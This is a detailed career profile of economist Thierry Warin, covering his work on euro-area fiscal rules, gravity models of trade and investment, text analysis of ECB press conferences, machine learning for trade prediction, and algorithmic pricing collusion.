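# Thierry Warin: career of an economist from euro research to data science and artificial intelligence

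## Doctorate, Middlebury College and research on the euro, 1997–2012

Thierry Warin is an economist who works on international business, data science and the economics of artificial intelligence. He is a professor at HEC Montréal, a business school unrelated to HEC Paris, where he worked earlier. His staff page, *Thierry Warin*, lists him as the current director of the Department of International Business and holder of a professorship in data science. He is also a principal investigator at CIRANO, a Montréal research centre that several universities share and that studies organizations and public policy. He does part of his work on AI through OBVIA, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology, a Québec-based research network. His early research was on money. He first studied whether the public believes a central bank, then whether governments that share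 a currency keep their promises about borrowing.

### Paris and the doctorate

Warin's 2013 CV lists a PhD in monetary economics and finance from ESSEC Business School, near Paris, in 2000. André Fourçans, an ESSEC professor who later wrote many papers with him, supervised his thesis, "Central Banks Credibility and Monetary Discipline, An Open Economy Model".

A central bank's promise of low inflation is credible, in the sense used here, if the bank will still want to keep it when the time comes. Once firms and workers have set prices and wages based on the promise, the bank has a reason to break it, because surprise inflation can raise output for a while. People who expect this do not believe the promise, and the country gets the inflation without the extra output. In an open economy, the public can also watch the exchange rate. In *A Game Theoretical Approach to Monetary Policy*, Fourçans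 and Warin (2001) modelled the signals that central banks send about their exchange rate policy, first over a fixed number of periods and then with no end date. The horizon usually matters in such models because a bank in its last period has no reputation left to protect.

Sources differ on which school awarded the doctorate. RePEc Genealogy, an index of economists and their advisers that readers can help amend, lists Université Panthéon-Assas (Paris II), also in 2000, and a second adviser, Bertrand Lemennicier. HEC Montréal and a short biography at Polytechnique Insights, *Thierry Warin*, list ESSEC, as the CV does, but these institutional biographies presumably rely on information from Warin himself. The CV also lists a best-dissertation prize from Paris II in 2000, which suggests a tie to both schools, since a university would be unlikely to award a prize to a thesis it had no part in.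 A joint arrangement between the schools would explain all of this, but that is a guess, and settling it would require the thesis's deposit record.

From 1997 to 2000 Warin was also a lecturer at HEC Paris, ESSEC and the Sorbonne (Paris I). According to his CV, he worked as a journalist from 1996 to 2000 at *Euromag* and *L'Européen*, magazines on European affairs, and as a project manager from 1998 to 2000 at bfmbiz.com, the financial website of the radio station BFM, where he was part of the founding team. His first book, *Euro mode d'emploi* (1998), was a user's guide to the euro, published when the currency was about to arrive and French companies wanted to know what to do about it. The book won a prize from the French association of corporate economists.

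### Middlebury, 2001–2012

After a year in Montréal as a postdoctoral researcher, which included some lecturing and a first period at CIRANO, Warin moved to Middlebury College, a liberal arts college in Vermont. He was assistant professor of economics from 2001 to 2006 and associate professor from 2006 to 2012. He held a fellowship at Harvard's Minda de Gunzburg Center for European Studies in 2004–2005. At Middlebury, he directed the International Politics and Economics programme from 2006 to 2008 and the International Studies programme from 2008 to 2010. His CV also lists a post at Polytechnique Montréal that began in 2010, overlapping with his last years at Middlebury.

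Several of his co-authors in this period were undergraduates. His CV lists Peter Hennessy, Lindsay Wolff, Hubert Janicki and Kenneth Donahue both as honours students whose theses he supervised and as co-authors of published articles. Most of the work was about Europe, and much of it dealt with a set of rules called the Stability and Growth Pact. In October 2004 he was a visiting fellow at the European Commission's economics directorate in Brussels, where he gave a talk on the Pact. He also wrote the entry on it for the 2008 edition of *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, a standard reference work.

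### Why share a currency and then limit deficits?

When a government with its own currency borrows heavily, lenders ask for more interest, the currency may fall, and the country's central bank comes under pressure to help. In a currency union, the other members share some of these effects. Interest rates may rise across the whole area, the common central bank comes under pressure, and the other members may have to rescue a borrower that gets close to default. The benefits of the spending mostly stay in the borrowing country, so each government has a reason to borrow more than it would with its own currency. Warin and Wolff referred to this problem in the title of a 2005 article, "Europe's Deficit Free Riders".

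The Pact was the European Union's remedy, which Lindbeck and Niepelt describe as an attempt to make up for the inadequate incentives of national fiscal policy makers through an international agreement. It limits annual deficits to 3% of GDP and public debt to 60%, figures taken from the Maastricht Treaty's conditions for joining the euro.

The 3% deficit limit and the 60% debt limit are linked. Bertoncini and Fernandes (2014) trace the deficit limit to an assumption that GDP grows by 5% a year in money terms, 3% from real growth and 2% from inflation. At that rate, a country with a GDP of 100 and a debt of 60 has a GDP of 105 a year later. If the government has borrowed 3 in the meantime, it owes 63, which is still 60% of GDP. This result depends on the growth rate. If GDP grows by only 2% in money terms, the same borrowing leaves a debt of 63 and a GDP of 102, a ratio of about 62%. If growth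 stayed at 2% and the deficit at 3% of GDP indefinitely, debt would climb towards roughly 150% of GDP.

EU governments adopted the Stability and Growth Pact in 1997, and it took effect with the euro in 1999. Under its preventive part, the EU reviews national budgets to catch problems early. Its dissuasive part threatens persistent offenders with fines. *Stability and Growth Pact II* (Fourçans and Warin, 2007) starts from the fact that many governments broke the limits, the EU failed to impose the fines, and the EU then amended the Pact on 20 March 2005. The amendment tightened the preventive part and loosened the dissuasive part.

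Fourçans and Warin used game theory to examine whether this would work, treating each government as choosing its best move given the rules and the others' likely moves. They were concerned about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. They concluded that the new design would not prevent it and that governments would be less inclined to obey the Pact than before.

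In a simplified version of the argument (not their model), breaking the limit is worth B to a government, perhaps in votes before an election, and the government expects to pay a fine F with probability p. It overspends whenever B is larger than p × F. With B = 1, F = 5 and p = 0.3, the expected fine is 1.5 and the government stays within the limit. If a reform improves monitoring but makes the fine less likely, lowering p to 0.1, the expected fine falls to 0.5 and the government overspends. Fourçans and Warin (2004), in *Fiscal Policies Rules in a Monetary Union*, an earlier version of the same project, had already drawn the general lesson that governments adjust their behaviour to a new rule, so a rule may achieve little unless somebody enforces the penalties.

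This result comes from a model, and a defender of the 2005 reform could reasonably reply that governments also fear bad publicity and nervous lenders, and that earlier warnings could add to both. Enforcement seems to be the harder problem. A fine increases the offender's deficit, and the ministers who vote on it may be fined next, so few ministers want to carry out the threat when the time comes. Warin's thesis dealt with the same problem among central bankers.

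Others wanted to drop the rule, arguing that it left countries less able to respond to trouble. Warin's *Should Europe Get Rid of the Stability and Growth Pact?* (2004) took up that question. By 2010, after the financial crisis, the title of one of his articles called for a third, "à la carte" version of the Pact.

### The gravity model

For questions that data could answer, Warin's main tool in these years was the gravity model, which Jan Tinbergen and Pentti Pöyhönen had introduced independently in the early 1960s. It borrows its form from physics. Trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them:

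T = A × (Y₁ × Y₂) / D

T is the trade flow, Y₁ and Y₂ are the two GDPs, D is the distance, and A is a constant that sets the scale. If a country with a GDP of 2,000 billion has a neighbour with a GDP of 1,000 billion 500 kilometres away, and A is 0.01, the predicted trade is 0.01 × 2,000 × 1,000 / 500, or 40 billion. With a second partner that has a GDP of 3,000 billion and is 1,000 kilometres away, the predicted trade is 60 billion, one and a half times as much, because the partner's GDP is three times as large but the distance is twice as great.

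In practice economists take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition, and let the data decide how strongly each term counts:

ln T = a + b₁ ln Y₁ + b₂ ln Y₂ − c ln D + e × EMU

The variable in the last term equals 1 if both countries belong to the monetary union (EMU) and 0 otherwise. A coefficient e of 0.7 would multiply the flow by 2.718^0.7, or about 2, so the 40 billion above would become about 80 billion.

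Warin used the same equation to study two other flows, investment and migration. His CV also lists gravity-model papers on southern African trade and illegal drugs.

### Does a shared currency make countries fit to share it?

In 1961 the economist Robert Mundell asked which regions should have a single currency. A country that shares a currency can no longer devalue or set its own interest rates when a slump hits it alone, so economists at first concluded that countries should be similar, or able to absorb such shocks in other ways, before they join. Economists call a region that meets this condition an optimum currency area, and by most accounts Europe in the early 1990s was not one.

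Mundell himself reversed the argument in a 1973 paper. He suggested that a common currency, by removing exchange-rate risk, would encourage people to hold assets in each other's countries, and that a country in a slump would then share its losses with the rest. In 1998 Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose made a similar case about trade, arguing that countries could become suited to a common currency after adopting it. Paul Krugman had worried that easier trade would instead lead regions to specialize and so make their slumps less alike.

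In *Testing Mundell's Intuition of Endogenous OCA Theory* (2008), published in the *Review of International Economics* in 2009, Warin, Wunnava and Janicki returned to Mundell's own channel, capital. They measured it by foreign direct investment, meaning the purchase of at least 10% of a foreign firm. Their data are yearly flows from 1994 to 2005 between the fifteen countries that made up the EU before its 2004 enlargement, with Belgium and Luxembourg treated as one unit. The explanatory variables include the two economies' combined size, their similarity in size, the distance between them, and the gaps between their interest rates, budget deficits and debts. Each of these also appears multiplied by the EMU switch, so that its effect can differ inside the euro area.

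The main result is that investment doubles when both countries use the euro. This estimate comes from the sum of eight terms. The variable indicating that both countries use the euro has a coefficient of −6.08 on its own. Its product with market size has a coefficient of 0.40, which contributes +5.56 at the sample's average market size. Adding the other six terms gives 0.7075, which corresponds to an increase of about 103%.

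Distance also matters less inside the euro area. Its coefficient is −0.37 in general and −0.10 between euro members, so doubling the distance measure cuts investment by about 23% in the first case and 7% in the second. Warin and colleagues call this an "anti-gravity" effect, although distance still reduces investment between euro members. Larger gaps between budget deficits went with less investment among euro members, which they read as a sign that the Pact reassured investors. Contrary to their expectations, convergence in long-term interest rates went with lower investment inside the euro area. This conflicts with part of what Warin, Wunnava and Janicki (2005) had written three years earlier in *Endogenous OCA Theory*, where they summarized the first version as showing that convergence in interest rates, fiscal policy and debt helped to attract investment.

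The doubling also deserves some caution, because it is the small remainder left when two large numbers are combined, and the paper gives no margin of error for the result. Fourteen units give 182 directed pairs, or 2,184 possible observations over twelve years, and the regression uses 1,127 of them, barely half. It includes a dummy variable for each country but none for each year. The euro's coefficient may therefore reflect some of the boom in cross-border mergers around 2000, just after the euro arrived, although pairs outside the euro serve as a rough control group. Warin and colleagues also acknowledge a known criticism of their estimation method, that it can make results look more significant than they are.

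They also compared their estimate of a doubling with Frankel and Rose's estimate that currency unions triple trade. In 2015, however, Reuven Glick and Rose reported that earlier large estimates of this kind did not hold up under newer methods. Warin returned to investment in the euro area after the sovereign debt crisis, using a structural gravity model, which is based more firmly on trade theory.

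Even if the doubling is right, it covers only part of Mundell's argument. Warin and colleagues conclude that Europe was becoming an optimum currency area "in terms of allocation of capital". More cross-border factories and takeovers show that firms trust the currency, but investment flows don't show whether a Greek or Irish slump hurts less because German and Dutch shareholders bear some of the losses.

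### Migration and the welfare state

When the EU expanded eastwards in the 2000s, governments in western Europe worried that people would migrate for welfare benefits. Kahanec and Guzi (2022) note that several of these governments restricted newcomers' access to social protection to prevent "welfare tourism".

In *European Migration: Welfare Migration or Economic Migration?* (2008), Warin and Svaton tested the idea on migration flows into the same fifteen EU countries, using a gravity model extended with variables for economic conditions, welfare spending, geography and language. They found some of both kinds of migration. Higher social spending in the host country influenced where migrants went, as long as high unemployment there did not cancel out the effect.

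In the conference version, in *European Migration*, Svaton and Warin (2007) reported that welfare provision disproportionately attracted migrants from developing countries and from central and eastern Europe, and attracted migrants from other EU-15 countries much less. Old-age, family and social exclusion benefits attracted people from developing countries, while health care and family benefits attracted central and eastern Europeans. Svaton and Warin therefore argued for a more unified, or at least better coordinated, social policy across the EU.

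The correlation alone does not support that recommendation. Countries with generous welfare states also tend to be rich, safe and well run, and it is hard to tell from a model of total flows which of these features attracted migrants. Conditions at home matter too. Kahanec and Guzi cite a 2013 study by Lucia Kureková in which more generous welfare in the sending countries reduced migration from east to west.

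In *Choice or Mimetism in the Decision to Migrate?* (2009), Warin and Andrew Blakely added herd behaviour to a gravity model of migration into thirteen of the fifteen countries. They found that people tended to go where others were going. Economic activity, and labour market conditions in particular, played a lesser role. Networks in the receiving country did not consistently predict arrivals and may in some cases have reduced them. These results are in tension with the 2008 article, in which the effect of unemployment was strong enough to cancel the attraction of the welfare state.

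## Montréal posts and the move to data science, 2010–2026

### Polytechnique, CIRANO and HEC Montréal

Warin started at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, in 2010. His 2013 CV lists him as an associate professor of international and financial economics there until 2013, which overlaps by two years with his post at Middlebury. The CV gives no reason for the overlap, but the last Middlebury theses it lists date from 2009–2010, so he may have stopped teaching in Vermont and kept the title while on leave. At Polytechnique he ran the International Projects programme, co-founded a research group on the global management of technology and won the school's best-teacher award in 2011 and 2013.

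In April 2012 he became a vice-president of CIRANO, in charge of its new research field, international strategy and economics. Polytechnique Montréal's *Thierry Warin appointed Vice-President of CIRANO's new "international strategy and economics" research field* (2012) describes the job as leading the group's research, recruiting researchers and passing results on to ministries and companies.

Polytechnique dates his CIRANO fellowship from 2010, whereas CIRANO's biography dates it from 2001. His CV lists him as a researcher at CIRANO in 2000–2001. He also gave a talk there in 2002 and published reports through the centre in 2009, so his connection with it predates 2010. CIRANO probably counts from his first stay and Polytechnique from his move back to Montréal.

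Warin joined HEC Montréal in 2013. His CV, which records talks up to June of that year, lists him as an associate professor. SKEMA Business School, a later employer, announced in 2018 that he had been a full professor at HEC since 2013. The CV is better evidence because it dates from 2013 and he had no reason to understate his rank. SKEMA presumably combined his rank in 2018 with the year he arrived at HEC. The date of his promotion is unclear.

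CIRANO also lists him as a visiting scholar at Harvard's Weatherhead Center for International Affairs from 2015 to 2017. SKEMA described his Harvard visits as spread over almost ten years, but those with recorded dates, including his 2004–2005 fellowship, total about three years.

### Reputation, Twitter and big data

Warin's research began to shift toward social media at Polytechnique, before his job title changed. In December 2011 he and two colleagues presented a paper on how social media affect risk perception and reputation. A second paper followed in 2012, on corporate reputation "in Times of Social Media", and a third in 2013, "Corporate Reputation and Social Media: A Game Theory Approach". He had previously used game theory to study central banks and budget rules. He also had some earlier experience with online markets. He had spoken about open-source software in 2002, and he and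 a Middlebury student had studied differences in internet prices for identical goods.

By 2013 he was also presenting a survey of big data with two Polytechnique master's students, William Sanger and Bertrand Nembot. Both contributed to a longer report for CIRANO the next year, which Industry Canada, a federal department, helped fund. In *Un état des lieux sur les données massives*, Warin and de Marcellis-Warin (2014) defined big data by four features. The data may be structured, like a spreadsheet, or unstructured, like a tweet. They are almost unlimited in quantity and available in real time, and they usually follow the same people or things over time.

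Unstructured data are harder for economists to use. A tweet's date and sender fit in a table, but someone has to turn its meaning into numbers before a statistical model can use it. Warin and de Marcellis-Warin thought that structuring data would become its own field, between several disciplines. They also wrote that regression trees, a machine learning method, were sometimes more effective than older linear econometric models. Warin tested that claim on trade data eleven years later.

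Much of the report is an enthusiastic review of other people's results. It covers a study that used moods on Twitter to predict the direction of the Dow Jones index with 86.7% accuracy, and another in which tweets tracked the German parties' 2009 vote shares almost as closely as polls did. It also covers a failed attempt to predict the 2010 US congressional elections from tweets, and concludes that the method needs Twitter users who resemble the electorate. The report is less careful about health. It credits messages like those on Twitter with a well-known 2009 success in tracking flu, but that study used Google searches. Three months before the report came out, researchers had shown in *Science* that Google's flu tracker had been badly overestimating cases.

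The report's argument is about who owns data. Every company that collects data has a head office in some country, so Warin and de Marcellis-Warin argued that data have a "citizenship" with legal, political, moral and economic sides, even though they may seem to have no location. They also compared data to oil. The Bibliothèque de l'Assemblée nationale du Québec, the library of Québec's parliament, put the report first in a list of five readings for understanding big data.

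He then built Mondo International, an online platform for displaying international data, at CIRANO. It existed by the end of 2018, and he still runs it. CIRANO lists a project for distributing its material in 2026–2027. According to HEC Montréal, he took the Harvard Business Analytics Program, a data analysis course for working professionals, from 2018 to 2020. He had already been publishing on the subject for years, so the course can't have started his move to data science.

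### SKEMA's AI laboratory

In January 2019 Warin left for SKEMA, a French business school with campuses in several countries, to found and lead the SKEMA AI Global Lab. The school preferred the term "augmented intelligence", which usually means AI that helps people make decisions instead of replacing them. It gave the lab an initial budget of over 3 million euros and wanted it to become a leading centre within five years. It was also hiring six researchers to work on Warin's platform and, over two years, help companies in China, the United States, Brazil and France.

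The lab was to develop algorithms and specialize in predictive modelling. According to CIRANO's *Thierry Warin joins SKEMA Business School global augmented intelligence laboratory* (2019), the lab was based in Raleigh, North Carolina, with branches planned for Paris and Sophia Antipolis, a technology park near Nice.

The main product was SKEMA Quantum Studio, a platform that Warin created. SKEMA Business School's *Video explainer* (2019) says students and professors used it to apply data science and AI to globalization, innovation and digital transformation. Despite the name, it had no stated connection with quantum computing.

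Warin said at a conference in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, on 30 October 2019 that the lab should prepare managers for a knowledge economy by showing them what the new technologies can do and their growing risks. He also criticized governments that put engineering and computing first, according to SKEMA Business School's *SKEMA Brazil* (2019). He argued that those skills matter, but that the social sciences and humanities have to work out how to apply the technology to people's actual problems.

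SKEMA expected private money and a major technology partner to join the lab, but it is unclear whether either did, or whether the lab continued after its founder left. CIRANO's biography of Warin describes his SKEMA post in the past tense. He omits it from the list of former posts on a copy of his personal website, where he also calls himself the founder of "quantum simulations". That name resembles Quantum Studio, but the two may be unrelated.

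### Return to HEC Montréal

None of his institutional biographies gives the date of his return. SKEMA still presented him as the lab's head in late November 2019, and HEC Montréal lists a master's project he supervised that finished in January 2021. This suggests that he came back in 2020, but the evidence is weak because an earlier French version of his HEC profile also lists a project from September 2019, when he was certainly at SKEMA.

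He very probably still directs the Department of International Business. The French version, from about early 2025, and the current profile, which includes papers from 2026, both list him as director. So does HEC Montréal's undated staff directory, *Personnel by administrative unit*.

His other titles vary more between sources. HEC describes his professorship as one in data science for international business, and the French version adds "pedagogical innovation". He calls himself Professor of Data Science for Global Transformations. Polytechnique Insights lists him as a current fellow of Harvard's Digital, Data and Design Institute, while his website lists him as both a current and a former fellow. CIRANO still lists him as president of the International Trade and Finance Association, but HEC dates that term to 2020–2022.

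On the same website he describes his research as "moving from traditional econometrics toward data science approaches to global transformations". He says his current work combines the study of networks, natural language processing (the analysis of text by computer) and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. His publications fit this description, but many of the questions stayed the same. Two of his papers use new tools to study central banks and the gravity model, subjects he had worked on in France and Vermont.

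### What central bankers say

Warin's doctoral work treated a central bank's announcements as moves in a game, and twenty years later he was collecting the text of such announcements. *European Central Bank's monetary policy decisions* (Warin and Sanger, 2018) contains the text of all 205 press conferences that the bank's presidents gave between October 1998 and December 2016. Warin and Sanger split each one into the president's opening statement and the answers to journalists, which gave 410 texts and 914,499 words, or about 4,460 words per conference. They copied the texts from the bank's website and counted the answers by hand, and used the programming language R to count the words. Each row of their table covers one press conference and gives its date, the president's name and whether anyone else spoke.

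Warin and Sanger (2020), in *The Speeches of the European Central Bank's Presidents*, then used such texts to follow the bank's communication under Wim Duisenberg, Jean-Claude Trichet and Mario Draghi, and before and after the 2008 financial crisis. They applied text classification, which sorts passages into categories, and polarity analysis, which scores how positive or negative the language is. In its simplest form a polarity score is

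(P − N) / (P + N)

where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative words. A statement with 30 positive words and 20 negative ones scores 0.2. Scores like this let a researcher compare hundreds of speeches on one scale, which would be slow and subjective by hand. They also go wrong in ways that matter for central banks. A simple word list may count "unemployment" as negative in a sentence that announces a fall in unemployment.

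Word counts also can't show whether a difference in tone between Duisenberg and Draghi comes from the men or from the times, since Duisenberg left in 2003 and Draghi arrived in 2011. Of the three presidents, only Trichet spoke in office both before and after the crisis. Comparing his speeches from before and after 2008 is a cleaner test because the speaker stays the same.

*The Speeches of the European Central Bank's Presidents* introduces natural language processing into the study of central banking, according to its abstract in library catalogues. That claim is overstated, since Warin and Sanger's own 2018 article cites a 2015 paper by Diego Amaya and Jean-Yves Filbien on the similarity of the bank's statements, which is already a form of text analysis. The public dataset is probably the more useful contribution, because anyone can use it to check a claim about the bank's language.

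Warin applied similar methods to other collections. In 2019 he and Sanger published a dataset on 1,597 European political manifestos from 27 countries. It uses the Jaccard index to measure how similar the texts are. The index is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If two manifestos each use 100 different words and have 50 in common, the index is 50/150, or one third. A 2022 dataset pairs Tiger Woods's press conferences with his tournament results.

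### Machine learning and the gravity model

Since returning to Montréal, Warin has worked on several CIRANO projects about trade and transport along the St. Lawrence River and the Great Lakes, many of them with Martin Trépanier, a Polytechnique professor. Warin, Trépanier and Lucien Chaffa of CIRANO also went back to the gravity equation, which relates trade to economic size and distance. *Beyond PPML* (Chaffa, Trépanier and Warin, 2025) examines whether machine learning predicts trade better than the usual ways of fitting that equation.

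The oldest of these, ordinary least squares, works on logarithms and so has to drop any pair of regions with no trade, because zero has no logarithm. In 2006 João Santos Silva and Silvana Tenreyro proposed an alternative that has since become standard, Poisson pseudo maximum likelihood (PPML). It fits the equation to the trade values themselves:

T = exp(a + b₁ ln Y₁ + b₂ ln Y₂ − c ln D)

Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood (PPML) allows T to be zero in the data and gives more reliable estimates when large flows vary more than small ones. Chaffa and colleagues also tried two related estimators, gamma and negative binomial.

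They compared these with three machine learning methods, none of which requires researchers to specify the shape of the relationship in advance. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the distance is above some value. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of adjustable weights.

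The data are 1,090 trade flows for 2021: 90 between Canada's ten provinces and 1,000 between those provinces and the fifty US states. Chaffa and colleagues fitted each method on about four fifths of the flows and tested it on the rest. They used a basic equation, with GDP, distance and a variable for the national border, and a fuller one that adds a separate term for each exporting and importing region. These are the results in logarithms, without the zero flows:

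| Method | R², basic | Error, basic | R², fuller | Error, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.70 | 1.87 | 0.83 | 1.47 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 1.49 | 0.86 | 1.32 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 1.83 | 0.86 | 1.33 |

R² is the share of the variation in the test flows that a method accounts for. The error is the root mean square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones. On the basic equation, least squares has an error of 1.87, which means that a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 6.5. XGBoost reduces that factor to about 3.8.

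Most of that advantage disappears with the fuller equation, where least squares reaches 0.83 and XGBoost 0.87. Trade economists have treated the regional terms as standard since James Anderson and Eric van Wincoop argued for them in 2003, so the smaller gap is the fairer measure of what machine learning adds.

The comparison with PPML is harder to interpret because Chaffa and colleagues set its R² of 0.17 on the basic equation beside XGBoost's 0.85, but the first figure is for trade values and the second for logarithms. On trade values, XGBoost scores 0.65, the same as the gamma and negative binomial versions, although its errors are smaller. The paper also attributes the 0.17 to PPML in one table and to the negative binomial version in another. The 0.17 probably belongs to PPML, because its column has the tiny standard errors that PPML has everywhere else in the paper.

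Chaffa and colleagues conclude that machine learning loses accuracy once the zero flows are included, and that the older estimators then do somewhat better. Their figures don't really support this. Including the zeros raises the number of flows used for fitting by only about 3%, from 846 to 872. The apparent decline in accuracy comes mostly from switching from logarithms to trade values. When both runs use trade values, XGBoost's R² on the basic equation rises slightly with the zeros, from 0.65 to 0.68.

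The evidence for the older estimators is the negative binomial version's R² of 0.82 with the zeros included. But its root mean square error is 4,661, more than twice XGBoost's 2,191. Under the usual definition, a method with larger squared errors on the same test flows must have a lower R², so the two measures can't both be comparable across methods. By root mean square error, XGBoost predicts better with the zeros included too.

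The older methods have the clear advantage that their coefficients can be interpreted. In the basic equation, the border coefficient from least squares is 3.25, which implies that two provinces trade about 26 times as much as a province and a state of the same size and at the same distance. The three pseudo maximum likelihood estimates imply seven or eight times. The disagreement is large, but economists can see it and argue about which figure to believe. A random forest produces no such coefficient. It also predicts by averaging cases in its training data, so it is poorly suited to estimating the effect of a tariff higher than any in that data.

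The test covers one year and one pair of countries, with about 200 flows held back for checking. *Out-of-sample gravity predictions* (2025), an independent comparison that also included random forests and neural networks, found the standard gravity model hard to beat on average. But a combination of machine learning methods better predicted individual flows between two countries.

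## Research on pricing algorithms, platforms and competition, 2019–2026

Warin began writing about competition while he was at SKEMA. His main co-author on the subject is Frédéric Marty, an economist at Université Côte d'Azur and the French research agency CNRS, and a former board member of France's competition authority. One of their first joint articles, on how online platforms use AI, appeared in the last 2019 issue of the journal *Delphi*. They later studied how platforms treat the firms that depend on them, and what happens to prices when software sets them.

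### How a platform becomes a gatekeeper

In *Innovation in Digital Ecosystems*, Marty and Warin (2020) borrowed terms from management research, calling the company at the centre of an ecosystem a keystone player and the firms around it complementors. The company that runs an app store is a keystone player, for example, and app developers are complementors, as are small shops that depend on Amazon's marketplace. Marty and Warin described a paradox: complementors have never gained so much for their own innovation by joining a keystone's ecosystem, but the keystone may be tempted to capture what they invent.

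In *Digital Platforms' Information Concentration* (2020), Marty and Warin then tried to explain how a keystone becomes a gatekeeper. The European Commission had just proposed its Digital Markets Act, on 15 December 2020. Under the proposal, a gatekeeper has a strong economic position, links many users to many businesses, and is likely to keep that position.

Their explanation is a "vacuum effect", in which the platform draws in its complementors' information and the complementors gradually come to know less about the market. A shop that sells only through one marketplace, for example, may know too little about its customers or about what it would earn elsewhere to tell how bad its terms are.

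The model adapts a textbook model of shops that sell to tourists and locals, in which only the locals know where the cheap shop is. In the usual version, tourists become locals with experience. In Marty and Warin's version, a loyal complementor instead slowly becomes uninformed, like a tourist. Of L complementors, a share α is informed, and n platforms start with L/n complementors each at the competitive price. If one platform raises its price, its informed complementors leave. Its (1 − α)L/n uninformed complementors stay as long as the increase is smaller than the cost of finding and joining another platform.

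If 1,000 complementors are split evenly among 10 platforms, each platform serves 100. When 70% are informed, a platform that raises its price keeps only its 30 uninformed customers and may not cover its costs. When 20% are informed, it keeps 80, and the increase is probably profitable. A large informed group therefore discourages price increases, which also protects uninformed complementors.

The model is less convincing about how platforms become dominant. It assumes that complementors lose information over time, and one of its conclusions doesn't follow from its formulas. Marty and Warin write that the number of platforms, n, falls as α falls. But their equation is n = (1 − α)L/q, where q is the quantity at which a high-price platform breaks even. If L is 1,000 and q is 50, lowering α from 0.7 to 0.2 raises n from 6 to 16. The model needs a further assumption to produce fewer platforms.

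Their real-world evidence in 2020 was mainly accusations. The European Commission had charged Amazon with using its sellers' private data, and Texas and other US states had accused Google of withholding information from publishers about the advertising market it ran. The case against Google became stronger in September 2025, when the Commission ruled against its advertising technology business.

As a remedy, they favoured giving complementors access to their own data and the right to take it elsewhere, both of which were in the proposed Act. They did not want to break up the platforms. They compared their remedy with the views of Louis Brandeis, the US Supreme Court justice, who argued in the 1920s that small firms should be free to pool market information so that they could compete with the trusts. An obvious weakness of his argument is that firms that know each other's prices can also stop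 competing.

### Bandit algorithms

Software can produce the same result without the firms exchanging any information. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market, each instructed only to maximize its own profit. The programs used Q-learning, a method that learns the best action for each situation, such as a rival's price cut in the previous round. They learned to keep prices high, to punish a price cut with a short price war, and then to raise prices again.

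Marty and Warin (2023) turned to a simpler family, bandit algorithms, in *Deciphering Algorithmic Collusion*. A journal version appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Economy and Technology* in 2025. Bandit algorithms are named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payoffs has to divide plays between trying them all (exploration) and staying with the one that has paid best so far (exploitation). In pricing, each possible price is a machine and the profit is the payoff. A good bandit algorithm has low regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best option would have earned.

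The paper covers three such algorithms. The simplest, ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average so far, and with a small probability ε picks one at random. Thompson Sampling keeps a range of plausible payoffs for each option, draws one value at random from each range and picks the highest. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried. In its standard form, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, each option's score is

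average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option. After 100 rounds, an option with an average of 0.6 from 80 tries scores 0.94. One with an average of only 0.5 from 20 tries scores 1.18, so the algorithm picks it next. As n grows the bonus shrinks, and the algorithm settles on whatever has paid best.

A plain bandit algorithm doesn't distinguish between situations, so it can't learn a rule such as "cut the price if the rival did", which is how the Q-learning programs sustained high prices. If bandit algorithms also end up at high prices, a different mechanism must be responsible.

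### What the paper claims

Marty and Warin argue that bandit algorithms can find collusive prices by trial and error, may do so faster than other methods because they need little past data, and will be harder for regulators to interpret. They support these claims with a conceptual comparison to Q-learning and a review of legal cases, without simulating a market or using price data. They describe faster learning only as "technically plausible" and say that simulations could demonstrate it.

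A later policy note by Marty and Warin, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2025), cites their own 2025 work for simulations in which bandit programs gradually synchronize on high prices. The 2023 paper contains no such simulations. An earlier study by Hansen, Misra and Pai, *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), provides better support. In that study, every competing firm uses its own bandit algorithm and ignores its rivals. They found that prices can settle above the competitive level when the price experiments contain little random noise, and close to that level when they contain a lot.

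The following example shows how this can happen. It is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Two sellers each choose a high or a low price, and the table gives one seller's profit:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | 10 | 2 |
| Seller prices low | 14 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the low price earns more, so competition should bring each seller's earnings down to 6. But if both use identical software that always moves their prices together, each seller sees only two results, 10 when it prices high and 6 when it prices low, and its software learns to price high. This happens without any threat or signal between the programs. Each program wrongly estimates that a price cut loses money, because the rival's price fell every time it cut its own.

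If the rival instead prices high half the time at random, a high price earns 10 or 2, an average of 6, and a low price earns 14 or 6, an average of 10, so the software learns to price low. More generally, if the rival's price matches the seller's with probability m, a high price earns 2 + 8m on average and a low price earns 14 − 8m. The high price therefore earns more when m is above three quarters, even if the prices don't always match.

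This also suggests that UCB is more worrying than ε-greedy or Thompson Sampling. UCB has no random element, so two copies that start alike and earn the same profits will make the same choices indefinitely. Two copies of ε-greedy or Thompson Sampling experiment at different times unless they share the same random numbers, so their choices tend to diverge. Randomness in customer demand has the same effect, which fits the result of Hansen and colleagues.

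### Signals and advice to authorities

Much of *Deciphering Algorithmic Collusion* is about firms that use software to signal each other. In Alberta's wholesale electricity market, generators submitted offers for the next day, and the operator published them without names. Some firms gave their offers recognizable patterns so that rivals could tell who was proposing a high price. If nobody responded, a firm could change its offer up to two hours before it took effect, so the proposal cost it almost nothing. Marty and Warin liken such a signal to a contract offer that rivals accept by raising their own prices.

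They also suggest that bandit algorithms are good at reading signals, which is doubtful for the plain versions they describe. An algorithm that receives only its own profit as input cannot detect a pattern in a rival's offers. It would also need rivals' prices.

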